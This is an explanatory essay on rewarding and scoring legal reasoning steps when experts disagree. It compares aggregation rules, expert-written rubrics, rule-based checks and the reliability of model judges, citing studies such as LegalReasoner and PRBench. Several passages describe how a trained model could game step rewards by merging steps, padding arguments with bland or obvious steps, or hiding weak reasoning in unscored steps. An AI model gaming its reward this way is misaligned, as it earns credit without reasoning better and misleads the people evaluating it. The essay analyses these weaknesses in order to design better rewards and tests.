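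*LegalReasoner* (2025) describes a step scorer for court cases. Its automatic labels are based on three scores, for whether a step fits the facts and legal logic, makes progress, and could lead to the right result. GPT-4 supplies some of the scores by comparing the step with the facts, the court's reasoning and the judgment. The label is the lowest of the three scores, so a step that follows a dissenting judge's argument could easily count as an error.

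For *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) involved legal experts more closely, asking them to help define what makes a good legal answer, including whether its reasoning is complete, correct and in a sensible order. Fixed rules or a language model then scored whole responses against those criteria, and the researchers trained reward models to prefer the response with the higher score. The training data therefore don't record how far the experts would have disagreed about applying the criteria. Cai and colleagues also mention a process reward model for criminal law by Chen and colleagues (2026), which they describe as limited to one task.

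## What should a reward or a test do with a disputed step?

A scorer trained on soft labels might predict that 60% of lawyers would approve a reasoning step. Researchers still have to decide how much to reward a model for writing that step and how to combine the step's score with the scores of the other steps.

### Combining the scores

Suppose an argument has 43 steps and 95% of experts approve each one. Multiplying the approval rates gives 0.95 to the power of 43, or about 0.11. Taking the minimum or the average gives 0.95. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes both alternatives to multiplying. Taking the minimum treats an argument as only as good as its "weakest link". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward as a sum over steps, which here is 40.85.

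The table compares this argument with a shorter one, in which everyone approves three steps and half the experts approve the fourth.

| Rule | 43 steps, each at 95% | 4 steps, three at 100% and one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Sum | 40.85 | 3.50 |

The product favours the short argument, and the other three rules favour the long one. Most of these rules also let a model raise its score without reasoning any better. It can merge several steps into one if the scores are multiplied, or pad the argument with obvious steps if they are added. Padding also raises an average. Six more steps that everyone approves would lift the short argument from 0.88 to 0.95. The minimum doesn't reward padding, but it gives an argument with ten steps at 50% the same score as an argument with only one such step.

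### Who accepts the whole argument?

Approval rates for separate steps don't show how many experts accept all of them. Suppose five out of ten lawyers approve step 2 of the scooter argument, which classifies the scooter as a vehicle, and five approve step 3, which appeals to the rule's purpose. If the same five approve both, half the lawyers accept both steps. But if five lawyers put the rule's wording first and approve only step 2, and the other five put its purpose first and approve only step 3, nobody accepts both.

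The average is 0.5 and the product is 0.25 in both cases. The product would be right only if approving one step made a lawyer neither more nor less likely to approve the other. In general, if $p_t$ is the share of experts who approve step $t$, the share $A$ who approve every step lies within these limits:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_t (1-p_t)\Big) \;\le\; A \;\le\; \min_t p_t$$

Support for the whole argument therefore cannot exceed the minimum. For the 43-step argument, $A$ could be anything from 0 to 0.95. It would be 0.95 if the same few strict experts rejected every step.

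If each expert has labelled every step, researchers can find $A$ by counting the experts who passed them all. For a new argument, they can estimate $A$ with a model that predicts each expert's labels separately. Soft labels for individual steps aren't enough, because they don't record which experts approved which steps. The first-error convention gives $A$ directly, as the share of experts who find no error.

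A majority vote on each step can also mislead, because every step can pass even when most of the experts reject at least one. Suppose one lawyer approves steps 2 and 3, another approves only step 2, and a third approves only step 3. Each step passes by two votes to one, although only one lawyer accepts both. Legal theorists call a similar result in courts the doctrinal paradox.

An expert who rejects a step may still accept the conclusion. The lawyers who put wording first might think step 2 is enough to bring the scooter under the rule, and the others might think the same of step 3. All ten would then accept the conclusion, but none would accept the whole argument. Labellers should therefore also say whether the conclusion follows from the steps they accept.

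### Five ways to reward a disputed step

The table gives invented approval rates for four sentences a model could write about the scooter, and the reward each would earn under five rules. Half the lawyers put wording first and half put purpose first. The rule in the last column leaves a step unscored if between 10% and 90% of lawyers approve it.

| What the model writes | Expected approval, all lawyers | Expected approval, wording-first lawyers | Majority view | Penalty only if 90% reject | Disputed steps unscored |
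|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scooter is a vehicle, since it has a motor and carries a person. | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | – |
| A scooter is closer to a bicycle, so it isn't a vehicle. | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Whether a scooter is a vehicle depends on how one reads the bylaw. | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A scooter isn't a vehicle, since its rider needs no licence. | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

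**Rewarding the majority view** trains a model to sound confident even when experts are divided. A step that 51% of lawyers support earns as much as one that 99% support, so the reward does not encourage the model to mention the disagreement. The model also learns never to make the minority's argument. Datasets such as LEGIT have a similar effect because they check answers against a court's conclusions.

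Rewarding steps for expected expert approval encourages blandness. A sentence like "it all depends" gets the highest reward, so a model could fill an argument with such sentences without answering the question. A separate reward for reaching and defending a conclusion would help.

Training on expected approval also doesn't preserve the experts' split in the model's own arguments. If the model has to choose between the first two sentences, it gets the most reward by always writing the first. Many training methods limit this by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. With the usual penalty, of strength $\beta$, a model that started out writing the two sentences equally often would end up writing the first $e^{0.2/\beta}$ times as often as the second. At $\beta = 0.05$ that is about 55 times as often, even though 40% of lawyers prefer the second.

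**Penalising only steps that nearly all experts reject** lets a model use either school's arguments without penalty. However, it doesn't reward the model for choosing a strong argument over a weak one that 15% of lawyers accept, so a separate reward for good reasoning is needed. The rule also requires large panels, because a small panel can easily reject a contested step unanimously. It would penalise a new argument that almost nobody accepts yet, even if the argument was right.

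**Judging a step by the standards of a stated school or jurisdiction** removes most of the advantage of vagueness. Lawyers who put wording first rate the sentence that takes a definite position as highly as the one that doesn't. This approach suits jurisdictions best, because the park is in one place and has one set of laws, but a user could pick whichever school gives the answer they want. A model trained to satisfy one school will also learn that school's mistakes, so its answer should name the school and say how others might disagree.

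In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) built something similar for objectives such as accuracy and helpfulness. Their model has a separate output layer for each objective, and the user sets each layer's weight when the model writes. A version for law could have one layer per school, but giving two schools equal weight might produce an argument that neither accepts. For some objectives without an answer key, Shen and colleagues label a step positive if a model judge approves more than half of the continuations sampled from it, so a step that leads to acceptable results six times out of ten gets the same label as one that always does.

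**Leaving disputed steps unscored** avoids rewarding one side, but it still influences what a model writes. If the total reward is a sum, the model gets more reward by writing about uncontroversial matters. If it is an average over the scored steps, the model can put its weakest reasoning in disputed steps without lowering its reward.

When nobody has stated a school of thought, penalising steps that nearly all experts reject seems the safest of the five options, provided that something else rewards good arguments. When researchers know the jurisdiction, they should judge steps by its standards.

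### Checking the parts that rules can settle

Some steps don't need a panel because fixed rules can check them. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained models to assess risk of bias in medical trials, and checked the intermediate steps with rules from the assessment guidelines instead of a neural judge. The method's F1 score was up to 20% higher than that of leading models and 6.5% higher than that of training with rewards for the final result alone. The models' final ratings were also much more consistent with their intermediate decisions.

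This is good evidence for rewarding steps by rule where a field has written its rules down. But reviewers would still disagree over how to answer the guidelines' questions, and a model can follow the decision rules perfectly from an answer that half the reviewers would reject.

Law has comparable rules. If a model finds that a restriction on free expression had no legal basis, it can't consistently conclude that the restriction complied with the European Convention on Human Rights. A program could catch that contradiction without deciding whether the restriction was lawful. *LawThinker* (2026) describes a legal research system with a similar division. The system checks quoted statutes against an authoritative database but uses a language model to judge whether a law is relevant to the facts.

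### A step scorer that follows the court

*LegalReasoner* uses 58,130 Hong Kong cases to train a scorer for steps of legal reasoning. Each training label is the lowest of three scores. One score, "potential", is the share of continuations sampled from the step that reach the court's decision. If only one continuation in ten does so, the label can't be higher than 0.1, however well the step fits the facts and the law. The system treats any step scored below 0.5 as an error, classifies it as one of eight types drawn up with legal experts, and tries to correct it, for example by looking up the statute again.

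The full system correctly predicted whether the court had supported the claim in 80.3% of cases, compared with 72.4% for the same base model trained without these additions. Without checking and correction, the system reached 74.5%, so those additions account for most of the gain. Using the scorer only to choose the best of ten attempts gave 76.8%.

As with VersaPRM, these results don't show whether lawyers would accept the steps. The facts may also favour the court's conclusion, because GPT-4 expanded them using the court's reasoning and judgment. GPT-4 and judicial experts then checked that the facts didn't reveal the result.

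The researchers also compared the scorer with manual labels on 160 steps, and it matched 85.7% of them. Without "potential", it matched 78.3%. The paper's description of this test doesn't say who labelled the steps or whether the labellers knew the court's decision. If they did, the test partly measures how well the scorer predicts the court.

### Criteria written by experts

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria for judging whole answers. Other experts reviewed the criteria and considered 93.9% of them justified. But when pairs of experts applied the criteria to answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.589. Two lawyers can agree that an answer should explain an exception to a rule but disagree about whether it does.

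Such disputes can change a single answer's score a lot. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, and the score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If the positive weights add up to 100 and experts disagree about whether an answer meets one 10-point criterion, their scores for it will differ by 0.10.

*PRBench* combines two of the five options. It encouraged experts to indicate the jurisdiction in their questions, partly to reduce subjectivity. It also told them to write criteria that most readers would apply in the same way, which probably left many disputed points unscored. The criteria still discourage bland answers, because they give credit for practical guidance as well as for handling uncertainty.

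Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, settled disagreements before scoring began. Legal experts first agreed on standards for recurring situations, such as missing facts or legal uncertainty. For each Chinese legal question, several experts then drafted criteria independently, and reviewers merged the drafts into one list. This gives a consistent test, but the final list doesn't show which criteria only one expert thought necessary. The separate drafts would help show how far lawyers agree about what a good answer needs.

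### Scorers trained on mathematics

Even where annotators have settled on a label, existing scorers often miss errors outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues tested 13 process reward models on their science and logic solutions. The best, trained on mathematics, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but averaged only 37.4 on science and logic. These scores are harmonic means, so a model could get 37.5 by finding the first error in a quarter of the flawed solutions and passing three quarters of the flawless ones.

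Broader training seems to help. VersaPRM, which was trained on 14 subjects, is about a ninth of the size of the best math model but scored higher in biology (44.3 against 33.6). General-purpose models scored higher still, with Gemini 3.8 Flash averaging 63.8.

The two kinds of model also made different mistakes. On flawed solutions, the four best process reward models missed the first error 53% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the four best general models. When the first error was a mistake in background knowledge, which in law might be a misremembered statute, the process reward models missed it 67% of the time. The general models more often flagged an earlier step that the annotators had accepted, in 29% of the flawed solutions compared with 23% for the process reward models.

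If used as rewards, the process reward models would fail to penalize many unsound steps, and the general models would more often penalize sound ones. Some of the early flags may match the label of an annotator whom the other two outvoted. Comparing the flags with each annotator's labels would show how often this happened.

### Why agreement between model judges isn't enough

Expert panels are expensive, so researchers often use several model judges and treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) tested how much of that agreement comes from sharing a rubric. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored writing by other models. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the correlation between their scores averaged about 0.24. When the judges shared only five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) and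 wrote their own criteria under each, the correlation rose to about 0.62.

Song and colleagues conclude that the rubric's structure accounts for about 62% of the agreement, a figure apparently calculated by dividing the rise in correlation by the final correlation. That figure is uncertain. This part of the study covered texts by only two models, and judges with different rubrics are partly answering different questions, so they should agree less. Elsewhere the paper gives correlations of 0.43 and 0.53 for the same rubric-writing method and the same two models, which would lower the share to about a quarter.

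The wider warning that judges can agree and be wrong is still sound. The judges gave scores above 9 out of 10 to a business plan for a private tutoring company in China, praising its formatting and confident projections. None noticed that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. When the researchers had the judges write down relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude gave the plan 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9. The judges agreed less, even though two had become more accurate.

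Agreement among judges can't show that their judgments are valid, because they may all make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right about 80% of steps. If their mistakes are independent, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every step, but their majority is right only 80% of the time. The model judges in the European Court of Human Rights study agreed with one another on comprehensiveness but followed the students' scores only weakly.

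Agreement also depends on what researchers compare. Song and colleagues' judges ranked the 32 models in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed much less about individual texts (0.72). A reward has to be right about individual steps. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that changing a few words of a model judge's instructions could also move its score for finding errors in mathematics by 3 to 4 points.

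To check validity, researchers need evidence from outside the group of judges. They could plant known errors, such as a citation to a repealed statute, and count how many the judges find. For disputed steps, they would need labels from experts who haven't seen the models' scores.

### Reporting results when experts disagree

A test should report agreed and disputed steps separately. Suppose two models judge 1,000 steps. Experts nearly all agree about 800 of them and are divided over the other 200.

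| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 800 agreed steps | 90% | 85% |
| Matches the majority on the 200 disputed steps | 50% | 80% |
| Matches the majority on all 1,000 steps | 82% | 84% |

Model B has the higher total, but it makes 120 mistakes on the agreed steps, while model A makes 80. B leads because it sides with the majority more often on the disputed steps. If experts split 60/40 on those steps, an expert picked at random would match the majority only 60% of the time, so A's 50% isn't strong evidence of poor judgment. A better test would ask the models to predict the split on disputed steps and would report how far off their predictions are.

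The report should also score each model against each expert separately, and each expert against the rest of the panel. These scores show whether a model falls outside the normal range of expert opinion, and whether choosing a different expert would change which model ranks first. If the models write arguments instead of judging them, the main figures should be the share of experts who accept every step and the share who accept the conclusion.

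The confidence interval should account for the choice of experts as well as the choice of arguments. One way to calculate it is to redraw both at random many times and rescore the models each time. With only three or four experts, the interval will usually be wide, and a two-point lead like model B's may be due to chance.
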